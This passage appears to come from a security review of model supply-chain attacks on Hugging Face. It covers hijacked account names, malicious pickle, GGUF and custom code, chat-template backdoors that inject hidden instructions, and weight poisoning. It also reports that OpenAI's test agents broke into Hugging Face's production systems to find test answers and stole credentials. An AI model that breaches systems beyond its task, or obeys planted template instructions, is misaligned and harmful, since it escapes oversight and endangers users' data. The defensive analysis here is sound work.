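These impersonators left the real publishers' files unchanged, so a developer who wanted the official Privacy Filter or Qwen2 could have avoided the fakes by copying the full repository name from the publisher's website.

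### Account names that change hands

Checking the full name does not help if the name has a new owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers in Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name.

They illustrate the problem with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model `DentalAI/toothfAIry` finds cavities in dental images. Suppose DentalAI deletes its account. Applications that load the model get an error until a stranger registers the name "DentalAI" and uploads a different model called "toothfAIry". The applications then work again, but they load the stranger's model.

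The outcome is harder to notice if another company, Dentalligence, first buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so applications keep working and their developers have no reason to update the name. If DentalAI's old account then disappears and a stranger registers its name, a new "toothfAIry" model under that account overrides the redirect. The applications then load the stranger's files without an error or interruption.

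Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On Vertex AI, these models had a green check mark, which meant Google had verified that they could be deployed, not that their author was still the same. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each service and uploaded models with code that connected back to their own machine. When the services deployed the models, the researchers gained access to the computing environments that ran them. They later removed the malicious code.

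The researchers also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under account names anyone could register. These projects were at risk, but the researchers describe no case of a criminal using the method.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have gone, and blocks their deployment. This protects customers who use the catalogue, but not programs that load the same models directly from Hugging Face. The underlying problem remained when the researchers published their findings in September 2025.

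### New files under the right name

A thief with a publisher's password or access token can replace files without changing the name or the account. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers are more willing to let a repository's code run if they trust its publisher, so a thief also benefits from the publisher's reputation. Some publishers leave their credentials in public view. According to OpenAI's technical report, an AI agent it was testing in July 2026 found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in one public dataset and confirmed that they gave write access. The report does not identify the accounts, so it is unclear whether any held a popular model.

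An attacker may also use their own account and wait before changing the files. Mir2k, one of the two accounts in Düzgün's report, published a pair of GGUF models with a malicious Windows program hidden inside the files. At first, nothing in the models prompted users to run it. On 26 November, the account rewrote both chat templates so that the models' replies would include a request to run the program, while the name and publisher stayed the same. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before that date contain the hidden program without the altered template. The two models had 1,946 downloads in total.

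Mir2k's models looked like the work of a repackager. Substitution is especially hard to detect in repackaged models because users expect the bytes to differ from the original. Siddiq and colleagues describe a "malicious fork", in which an attacker takes a harmless model, adds harmful code and publishes the result as an improved or compatible version. HiddenLayer linked the false privacy filter to an account with six other repositories that contained a nearly identical malicious script. Some of these seem to have been malicious forks, since five had "GGUF" in their names, as conversions usually do.

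All five models that Düzgün found were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the original model's refusals. This label is an effective lure because the original publisher seldom offers such a version, so anyone who wants one has to get it from a third party. An attacker can also hide a malicious model among many similar ones. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels of this kind, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

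Düzgün found the five by scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Their 2,428 total downloads are described as "victims" in the report's title, although according to its text the hub counts downloads, not people. Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the scan looked only for altered templates and hidden data in GGUF files, not for every kind of tampering, and it could not count repositories that Hugging Face had already removed.

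Files can also change between the hub and the application. Many companies download software through a mirror, a server of their own that keeps copies. During the July 2026 incident, agents got a mirror at OpenAI to store their own container image, a program packaged with everything it needs to run, under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could then have received the agents' image instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A checkpoint in a mirror or local cache could be replaced in the same way, even if the copy on the hub was intact.

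### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A breach of the hub could affect many publishers' models at once. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find solutions to their test tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its tests four days later.

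OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also took production credentials and some private data. They went from a single process to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

The agents also reached source control, where the company stores its code, and downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the main code) and triggered the automatic checks that run on such proposals. Those checks ran a small program for the agents, which sent a signal over the network. The change was never merged or released, and it never reached the production systems. OpenAI does not name the repository. If an attacker changed the code that delivers model files, the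 hub could send altered checkpoints under the correct names while every publisher's own repository looked normal.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications hosted on the site. It makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and published software packages, which it says were "verified clean". The disclosure doesn't explain how Hugging Face checked the models, so it is hard to judge how much the lack of evidence shows. It does say that AI agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the attack's timeline and identified the credentials that the attacker had touched. Such an analysis can show that no recorded action altered a model, but it would miss an action that the log didn't record. The company could have ruled that out by comparing the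 model files with hashes or copies from before the intrusion, but the disclosure mentions no such comparison.

The models were probably untouched, since the agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter weights. But users had few ways to confirm this. A developer who had recorded a file's hash in June could compare it with the hash of the file on the hub in July. Someone downloading a model for the first time that week would have needed the publisher to supply a hash or digital signature through another channel, because an intruder who could replace the files might also have replaced the hashes shown beside them.

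Using a different catalogue would not necessarily have reduced this dependence. Saraf and Balassiano note that Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle (Google's data science site) all offer many models that originally came from Hugging Face.

### What pinning prevents

Pinning an exact version helps most when the files under a name change after the developer has chosen them. If a developer pins a good commit in June and an attacker uploads bad files to "main" in July, the application still loads the June version. If the publisher deletes the account and a stranger registers the name, the stranger's model has a different commit hash, so the application fails to load. That is inconvenient but much safer than running the stranger's model.

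By contrast, a developer who pinned the false privacy filter would have received the same malware every time. Pinning can also give partial protection. Anyone who pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have avoided the altered template but would still have had the malicious program on their disk.

A pin also gives limited protection against a compromised hub or mirror. The application sends the commit hash in its request, and the developer relies on the server to return the matching files. The older Hugging Face client checks only the length of an ordinary download, so a compromised server could return different files of the right length. To catch this, the developer would have to hash the downloaded files and compare the results with a record kept somewhere else.

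For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning a repository, copying it to storage the developer controls and loading the model from there. Later changes on the hub then don't affect the application. They also recommend searching a project's code for every reference to a model, including default settings and comments, because an abandoned account name could appear in any of them. An application that uses a pinned version or a private copy no longer receives the publisher's corrections, so the developer has to watch for these and decide when to update.

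Few developers seem to pin their models. The best available measurement is still from Yasmin and colleagues, who found that 12% of the projects they sampled did so. The sample predates the attacks described here, so habits may have improved since. But some of that 12% may have used a movable version label, so the share that pinned an exact commit may have been even lower.

Missing tools may be part of the reason. A package manager reads a project's list of software libraries and installs them. Yasmin and colleagues note that no such tool is widely used for pretrained models, so a developer usually has to look up and enter each commit hash by hand.

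## Harmful code and instructions in the model's files

A tampered checkpoint can have sound weights. The files around them may instead contain harmful code that runs while the model loads, or harmful text that enters the model's prompt.

Code that runs when a model is loaded has the same permissions as the program that loads it. It can steal passwords or install other software before anyone enters a prompt. A harmful chat template runs at every prompt and can normally change only the text the model reads. The damage from a template depends on whether the model follows the added instructions and on what the application allows the model to do.

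### Code that runs while a checkpoint loads

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Because the format has to handle almost any kind of object, an instruction can import a function and call it. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, so a file of weights can also start another program. The function runs as Python reads the file, even if nobody uses the model.

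Safetensors files contain no instructions for the loader to run, and the loader only copies numbers into memory. It also rejects a file unless the tensors (blocks of numbers) declared in the header fill it exactly, as Düzgün notes, so an attacker can't append anything. GGUF is less strict. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so an attacker can append a whole program without affecting the model. The appended program does nothing until something extracts and starts it.

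Converting a model to safetensors doesn't help if someone tampers with it during the conversion. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reports that HiddenLayer found a way to hijack models through Hugging Face's conversion tool.

Safetensors also doesn't secure the custom code that many popular models need. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require the user's permission to run such code. They also cite Siddiq and colleagues, who counted more than 45,000 repositories across five platforms with model code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates this code from the rest of the user's machine.

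Li and colleagues wrote custom model code that finds secrets, such as access keys, in a developer's private training data and makes the model memorise them during fine-tuning. The attacker later extracts the secrets by querying the finished application. In the main setting, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time, even though the training machine had no internet connection. The attack needs a training run, so it would not affect an application that reuses a checkpoint without further training.

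### Flaws in the custom-code safeguard

A configuration file can name Python files in the repository for the library to run. The `trust_remote_code` option is supposed to prevent this unless the developer agrees, but in 2026 researchers found several ways to bypass it.

The most serious flaws were in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which developers install about 200,000 times a day. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that a malicious repository could run code on any machine that loaded it, without the developer's permission. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so an attacker only had to make the two steps receive different content.

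One flaw let the loader pick up a Python file that the check had not looked for. Another arose because the check and the load used separate requests to the hub, about 0.3 seconds apart, so an attacker who changed the configuration between them could get code past the check. It would be hard to target a single victim this way, but the owner of a popular repository could briefly upload a bad configuration, restore the good one and expect to catch some of the people downloading at that moment. Pinning an exact commit should prevent this, because both requests would then refer to the same files. Another flaw skipped the check altogether when the model came from a local copy, so developers who had copied a repository to their own storage for safety were not protected from code already in it.

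Zafran, where Zaban and Shani work, reported the first two flaws in March 2026. Hugging Face fixed the known variants on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code. When Zafran published the details on 27 July, anyone who had updated the library since the fix was already safe from those variants.

The Transformers library had a similar problem. Researchers at Pluto found that a malicious model could run code even when the developer had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to false (Underhill, 2026, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*). An article on longform.social describes two HiddenLayer findings from the month before. In one, a database server ran code because of a model's configuration on Hugging Face. The other attack needed only small changes to a tokenizer file. Tokenizer files are normally plain data, so a developer who inspected only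 the Python files in a repository could have missed it. Keeping the loading software up to date therefore matters as much as inspecting the checkpoint.

### Instructions hidden in the chat template

The author of a chat template can add instructions that the user never sees. In February 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how well this works as a backdoor. They took GGUF models and added fewer than ten lines to each template, following a simple rule:

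- trigger in the user's latest message: the model reads a hidden instruction, then the normal prompt
- no trigger: the model reads the normal prompt

Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so ordinary questions can't reveal the backdoor. But the template is readable, so anyone who opens it can look for the added lines.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, combining a clean or altered template with a prompt that did or didn't contain the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Together they cut it to 14.8%.

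The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood, in the same confident tone as before.

Models differed widely in how far they followed the hidden instruction. Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of the triggered questions correctly. Larger Llama models were easier to corrupt, with accuracy on these questions falling steadily from 19.2% for the smallest to 0.2% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. The two Mistral models showed the opposite pattern, with the larger one resisting more.

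In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the models to include a link chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, the models included a visible link in about 90% of answers on average, a link inside an invisible comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. No link appeared in the other conditions. Three of the models behaved almost the same in four different programs for running models, as expected, since all four programs run the template that comes with the file.

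The consequences are more serious when the model is part of an agent, a program that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, the triggered attack succeeded in 61% of runs with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the success rate was at most 0.8% for every model. The attack often failed on Qwen3-8B because the model's reasoning stayed on the user's task or used up the available tokens, which the researchers don't regard as a safety feature.

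The defences included with the two agent test sets were of little use because they check messages and web pages for malicious text. The template adds its text to the system prompt, which the model treats as authoritative. One defence reduced Mistral-8B's attack rate on the second test set from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

Fogel and colleagues also altered the template of a model behind a shopping agent. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent an invented customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. The trials were few, but they show that an attack can succeed without the user seeing anything go wrong.

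The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face to test whether it would detect them. Its usual checks for malware, unsafe pickle files and other known problems produced no warnings, and the researchers then removed the models. They had reported the weakness in June 2025, and Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, said that users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

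### Attacks found on Hugging Face

By November 2026, attackers were using altered templates against real users. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories in Düzgün's scan contained GGUF files. According to ThreatRoundup, the scanning program read 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious models, or about one per 45,000 GGUF repositories.

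Two of the five were the Mir2k models. The account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with the Windows program appended after the weights, but their templates stayed clean until 26 November. The new templates put a command at the start of every answer. If a user ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

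Because of this delay, a reviewer who inspected only the template on the day of upload would have missed the attack. Comparing the file's length with the length declared in its header could have revealed the extra program from the start. Mir2k tried to hide the program from cruder checks by adding half a megabyte of filler after it in one model and using compression in the other. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file.

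The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and targeted agents instead of people. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. KIberblick points out that this works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The three copies had 482 downloads in total, and nobody has shown that any agent ran the script.

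In both campaigns, loading the model did no harm by itself, but loading the fake Llama 3.2 model that an AI agent published on 24 November did. JFrog concluded that the agent was running in ARTEX, a tool for AI-driven security testing. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes how criminals have also adopted the tool. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

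The false Llama model contained no real weights, but the agent had built in three ways to run the same kind of code. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files carried a copy of the payload, and its chat template was written to break out of the template engine. According to ThreatRoundup, the code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after publication, the code ran on the machine that had made it, and the agent leaked its own access key and database password.

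Default settings would have stopped all three methods on an up-to-date machine. PyTorch has blocked pickle files of this kind by default since version 2.6, Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment, and custom code needs the developer's permission. But some servers run templates without restrictions, and developers often permit custom code because so many popular models require it.

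About five hours later, the same account published another model that had no weights and relied on custom code. Hugging Face gave no warning about it because it had no pickle file for the scanners to find. The code searched for file locations and settings that appeared to belong to one particular model-hosting service, which suggests a more specific target.

### How far flagged models have spread

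The campaigns of November 2026 were small, but scanners have flagged thousands of other models as unsafe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, investigated where people use them. They started from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026, and searched for them in four places:

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
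|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing its own software, with 976 references in 350 repositories. A sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads ranks second. It appears in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications, and has 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which have moved to safetensors. Of all 419 derivatives in the study, 43 are also flagged. The rest are not necessarily safe, because many derivatives, including most in the classifier's family, had never been scanned.

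A program can refer to a model without ever loading it, so the researchers examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each program into a graph of how data moves through it, marked the flagged model's name, and searched for recurring patterns around it. The patterns fell into four groups. A program might pass the name straight to a loading function, store it in a variable first, send it through a function the developer had written, or load the model only after checking a practical condition, such as whether a copy was already on disk. The code didn't check a hash or verify where the model came from in any of the patterns.

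The method behind this finding may have missed some careful projects. The search returned the most frequent patterns, so a check that only a few developers write would not appear. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs to simplify them, and a pinned commit hash is a text value. The result therefore shows that checks are not a normal part of loading code, though some developers may still make them. The result is consistent with the low pinning rate that Yasmin and colleagues found.

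The researchers then looked for code that loaded a flagged model in the way the flag warned about. They found 554 relevant places and judged 553 vulnerable. In 272 of these, the loading function had no built-in protection against pickle code. In another 261, protection was available but the developer had left it out or switched it off. The remaining 20 involved other unsafe formats. Separately, 48 places allowed custom code to run.

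The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger for users of current software. It includes programs that call PyTorch's loading function without specifying the restriction on pickle files, which PyTorch now applies by default. Programs that turn the restriction off or run on older versions of PyTorch remain exposed.

### Unsafe formats and real attacks

The 16,977 flags are not a count of attacks. Protect AI sorts them into three categories: code that runs when a file is loaded, harmful operations that run while the model is in use, and backdoors in the model's structure. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the total number of flags in each category. Of 289 models in their code sample, they list 237 flagged for code that runs on loading, 59 for operations during use (some models had both), and none for backdoors.

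A pickle file in the loading category might contain a program that steals passwords, or it might only use a feature that an attacker could also use. At one point Nguyen and colleagues describe flagged models as confirmed malicious, but the most widely used examples don't fit that description. Hugging Face's own test model is almost certainly not an attack on its users. YOLO11, the flagged model with the most derivatives, is in the account of its developer, Ultralytics. The researchers describe how someone might exploit the sentiment classifier, but report no harm from it.

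Most of the widely used flagged models therefore probably use a risky format but are not malicious. No published count confirms this, and the share could differ among the thousands of flagged models that appear in no public code. A risky format still matters to developers because it makes a later attack easy. If someone took over the account that hosts the sentiment classifier and replaced its pickle file with a malicious one, hundreds of projects would already contain the code to load it.

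### How well scanners and safe formats work

Safe formats are the more dependable defence because they do not require anyone to recognise an attack. They cover only some of the routes, however:

| Where the harm is | What prevents it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Safetensors, or a recent PyTorch with default settings | Older software and programs that switch the protection off |
| Custom model code | Refusing permission to run it | Models that need the code, and flaws in the loading library |
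| Chat template | Using a template that the developer has reviewed | Models with no trustworthy original to compare against |
| Data appended to a GGUF file | Rebuilding the file from its declared contents | Copies that nobody has rebuilt |

Chat templates are the largest gap in the protection that safetensors provides, since repositories that use the format have them too. A restricted template engine prevents a template from running programs on the user's machine, but it can't prevent the template from adding words to a prompt, since templates are designed to do that.

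Scanners could in principle fill the gap, but they have done poorly against the recent attacks. None of the hub's checks caught Fogel and colleagues' uploads, and the agent's second model passed without a warning. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. A model with 7 billion weights is larger than that even at four bits per weight, so a program appended to it would escape the scan. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research showing that attackers can hide code from PickleScan, a widely used tool, even in the pickle files it is designed to check.

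These individual failures don't show how often scanners miss malicious files or raise false alarms. To measure either rate, researchers would have to run a scanner on files they already knew to be clean or malicious, and none of these studies did that. False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If a scanner caught all five malicious models among the 226,310 GGUF repositories but wrongly flagged one clean repository in a thousand, it would raise about 226 false alarms. Only about 2% of its warnings would be genuine, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

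Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for templates that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. This scan would have caught their own altered models, but an attacker who knew about it could disguise the code. The researchers also published a tool that compares a downloaded template with the original publisher's, but they consider it impractical for a whole hub because it detects any change, including the many harmless ones that companies make to add their own instructions or safety rules.

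Reviewing templates is more practical for a single application, whose developer needs to check only one and can then supply that copy instead of the one in the file. A hub could do something similar on a larger scale. In April 2026, the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, according to Fogel and colleagues. Reviewers could read them all, record a hash for each harmless one, and then examine only new templates. Mir2k's templates would have come up for review on the day they changed.

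## Hidden behaviour planted in the weights

A developer who loads only safetensors files, refuses custom code and supplies a reviewed chat template has closed most of the routes described so far. But someone could still have trained or edited the weights to make the model give harmful answers, and a malware scanner would not detect this because the files contain no malicious code.

### Two conditions for a weight backdoor

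A weight backdoor is easiest to define by comparison with a clean model, meaning the model as it would have been without the tampering. The tampered model meets two conditions:

- Match: without the trigger, it behaves like the clean model and performs as well.
- Departure: with the trigger, it shows the harmful behaviour far more often than the clean model does.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests backdoored models with and without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of trials without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. The paper also tests phrases that resemble the trigger, which the models mostly ignored. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for backdoors, found that part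 of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor in its own test models. A backdoor can therefore respond to more inputs than the attacker intended.

Both models have to run with the same chat template. Otherwise an altered template could produce exactly this pattern while the weights were sound.

Ordinary benchmarks test only how a model behaves without the trigger, because the people who wrote their questions didn't know it. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of not containing it. Even if it appeared once, one strange answer would hardly change the score. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean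 model of the same size. A good score is about equally likely with or without a backdoor, so it gives a developer almost no reason to rule one out.

### Flaws that resemble a backdoor

The two conditions describe behaviour and leave out how it got there. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" as well as malicious changes can make a model act normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. Four other flaws are easy to confuse with a planted backdoor:

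| Flaw | Where it appears | Did someone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited bias | Across many ordinary prompts, following patterns in the training text | Usually not |
| Accidental error | Wherever the model lacks knowledge or skill | No |
| Removed safeguards | On harmful requests from anyone, without a trigger | Yes, and the publisher often advertises it |
| Censorship by the publisher | On a range of sensitive subjects | Yes, sometimes because the law requires it |
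| Weight backdoor | On inputs that contain the trigger | Yes, and the attacker hides it |

Removed safeguards are the easiest case to distinguish from a backdoor. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), fairly light fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and produce an "uncensored" variant. That variant answers harmful requests from anyone, without a trigger, so it is not a backdoor. A backdoor could instead switch off refusals only for people who know the trigger, and the model would still refuse harmful requests in an ordinary safety test.

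Censorship is closer to a backdoor, as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 illustrates. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of mostly Western models. R1 deviated more in all ten categories of questions on subjects sensitive in China, but not significantly on politically sensitive American subjects. A version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such deviation, so something outside the original weights may explain part of the difference. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers. It also traces some of the censorship to post-training, and reports that other groups have reduced it by fine-tuning or editing the weights.

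R1 behaves normally on most subjects and differently on a few, which fits the pattern of a backdoor. It differs from a backdoor in that anyone can guess the subjects and ask about them. R1 also has no clean original to compare it with, because the publisher's own release is the original.

### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

A side effect on an unrelated task is harder to classify. CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain political subjects. The researchers ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model.

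Another language model graded the code for vulnerabilities, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded. Lawfare reports that 19% of R1's responses were vulnerable when the prompt had no political wording, compared with 16% for a Western open model. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of R1's responses were vulnerable.

CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but that is relative to the baseline, and the absolute increase is about eight percentage points. Each description had 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 for the baseline if it also had 250. If the responses were independent and the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the roughly 120 comparisons. The broader pattern is better evidence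 than this one figure, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned the program in detail in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. Censorship is an easy explanation for the refusals but not for the insecure code, because no known Chinese rule requires a model to write bad code for Tibetans.

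CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to do this. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely. R1 may have learnt to associate these groups with something bad, and so behaved badly in general when a prompt mentioned them.

Later experiments make this explanation plausible without confirming it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code to see whether they would start to misbehave in other ways. Only two did so consistently, and one was DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same number of weights as R1. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, then on up to about 43,000 examples of good behaviour. The misbehaviour declined under ordinary testing but persisted when the system prompt mentioned coding, a condition nobody had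 chosen as a trigger. However, both experiments tested whether training on insecure code leads to wider misbehaviour, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation needs political training to lead to insecure code.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder poses a similar problem. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor, and that it wrote safer code for a Chinese organisation. Spillover from censorship explains this less well, since American companies are not a forbidden subject in China, but a model could also learn hostile associations from ordinary text.

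### What would distinguish intent from a side effect

The flaws themselves offer some clues about whether they were planted. An attacker who plants a flaw in generated code wants one that works and that they know how to exploit, so the same weakness should recur. R1's flaws were varied and often clumsy. In one example, it left secret values in the code and produced a program that was not valid PHP, which is of little use to an attacker. In another, it built a website for a Uyghur community that didn't check who could open the administration page. An attacker could use that flaw, but any visitor could find it.

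The kind of trigger is a weaker clue. An arbitrary phrase unrelated to the behaviour suggests deliberate design, while a gradual effect across related subjects suggests learned associations. But attackers can also choose ordinary triggers. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, which a user at that company would supply without the attacker's help.

Further comparisons could help distinguish between the explanations. The customers CrowdStrike named in its tests included the Islamic State. If R1 wrote equally bad code for every group it associates with wrongdoing, a general side effect would be more likely than a plan to harm Tibetans. Researchers could also train a clean model on political refusals alone and test its code before and after. If the code became less secure, that would show that the side effect can happen, though not that it happened to R1.

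The training records would be the strongest evidence. Examples that paired Uyghurs or Tibet with deliberately insecure code would point to intent. If the political examples contained no code and the model's code became less secure only after training on them, a side effect would be much more likely. Normally, only the publisher has these records and the checkpoints saved between training stages.

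A joint report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This finding is consistent with either explanation. The report has a classified annex, so the public text may omit some of the evidence.

Developers can protect themselves without knowing whether a hidden behaviour was planted deliberately. A bank that receives insecure code has the same problem either way. Intent matters more for predicting what else the model might do and for deciding whether to trust its publisher's next release.

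### Three routes into the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor before, during or after the training that produces the checkpoint. The routes differ mainly in the access they require:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining text | A way to publish text that a model developer will collect | The text may never reach the training set, and later training may weaken its effect |
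| Further training of a clean checkpoint | A copy of the weights, a small budget and somewhere to publish the result | Getting people to use the altered copy |
| Direct editing of the weights | A copy of the weights, an editing method and somewhere to publish the result | The same, and known methods suit narrow changes best |

Hidden behaviour planted through poisoned text could reach everyone who uses the developer's official checkpoint, which would still have the correct name and a valid hash. For the other two routes, the attacker has to replace the official files or attract users to a copy, using the methods already described for impersonators and repackagers.

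Further training is cheap. According to ThreatCluster, the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear demonstrated a backdoor in an open-weight model in July 2026, and *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* puts the cost at under $100. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents BadSeek, a model its developer built to show that running a model offline doesn't make it safe. Both are demonstrations, but they suggest that weight backdoors are within the means of ordinary criminals.

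An attacker may not need to control the whole fine-tuning run. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples so that it would obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended far more on the number of poisoned examples. A contractor who supplies a small part of a company's fine-tuning data might therefore be able to plant a backdoor without accessing the weights.

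Direct editing of a model's weights requires no conventional training run. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how their company, Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a small part of the weights to replace one stored fact. The altered model said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* notes that such editing methods were originally meant for beneficial purposes.

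Mithril published the model under an account name that left out the "h" in "Eleuther". The page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, according to the AI Incident Database, but it didn't disclose the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted the model was malicious.

The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This supports the claim that benchmarks can fail to detect an edit, but a toxicity test would be unlikely to detect a changed fact about the Moon anyway. The result also doesn't show that the edit left every other fact unchanged. Mithril had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a product to prove where models come from.

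PoisonGPT is an imperfect example of a backdoor because its trigger was a common question, and any teacher who asked it could have noticed the mistake. Its importance is historical, as an early demonstration that someone could alter a language model, imitate its publisher and put the result on a public hub.

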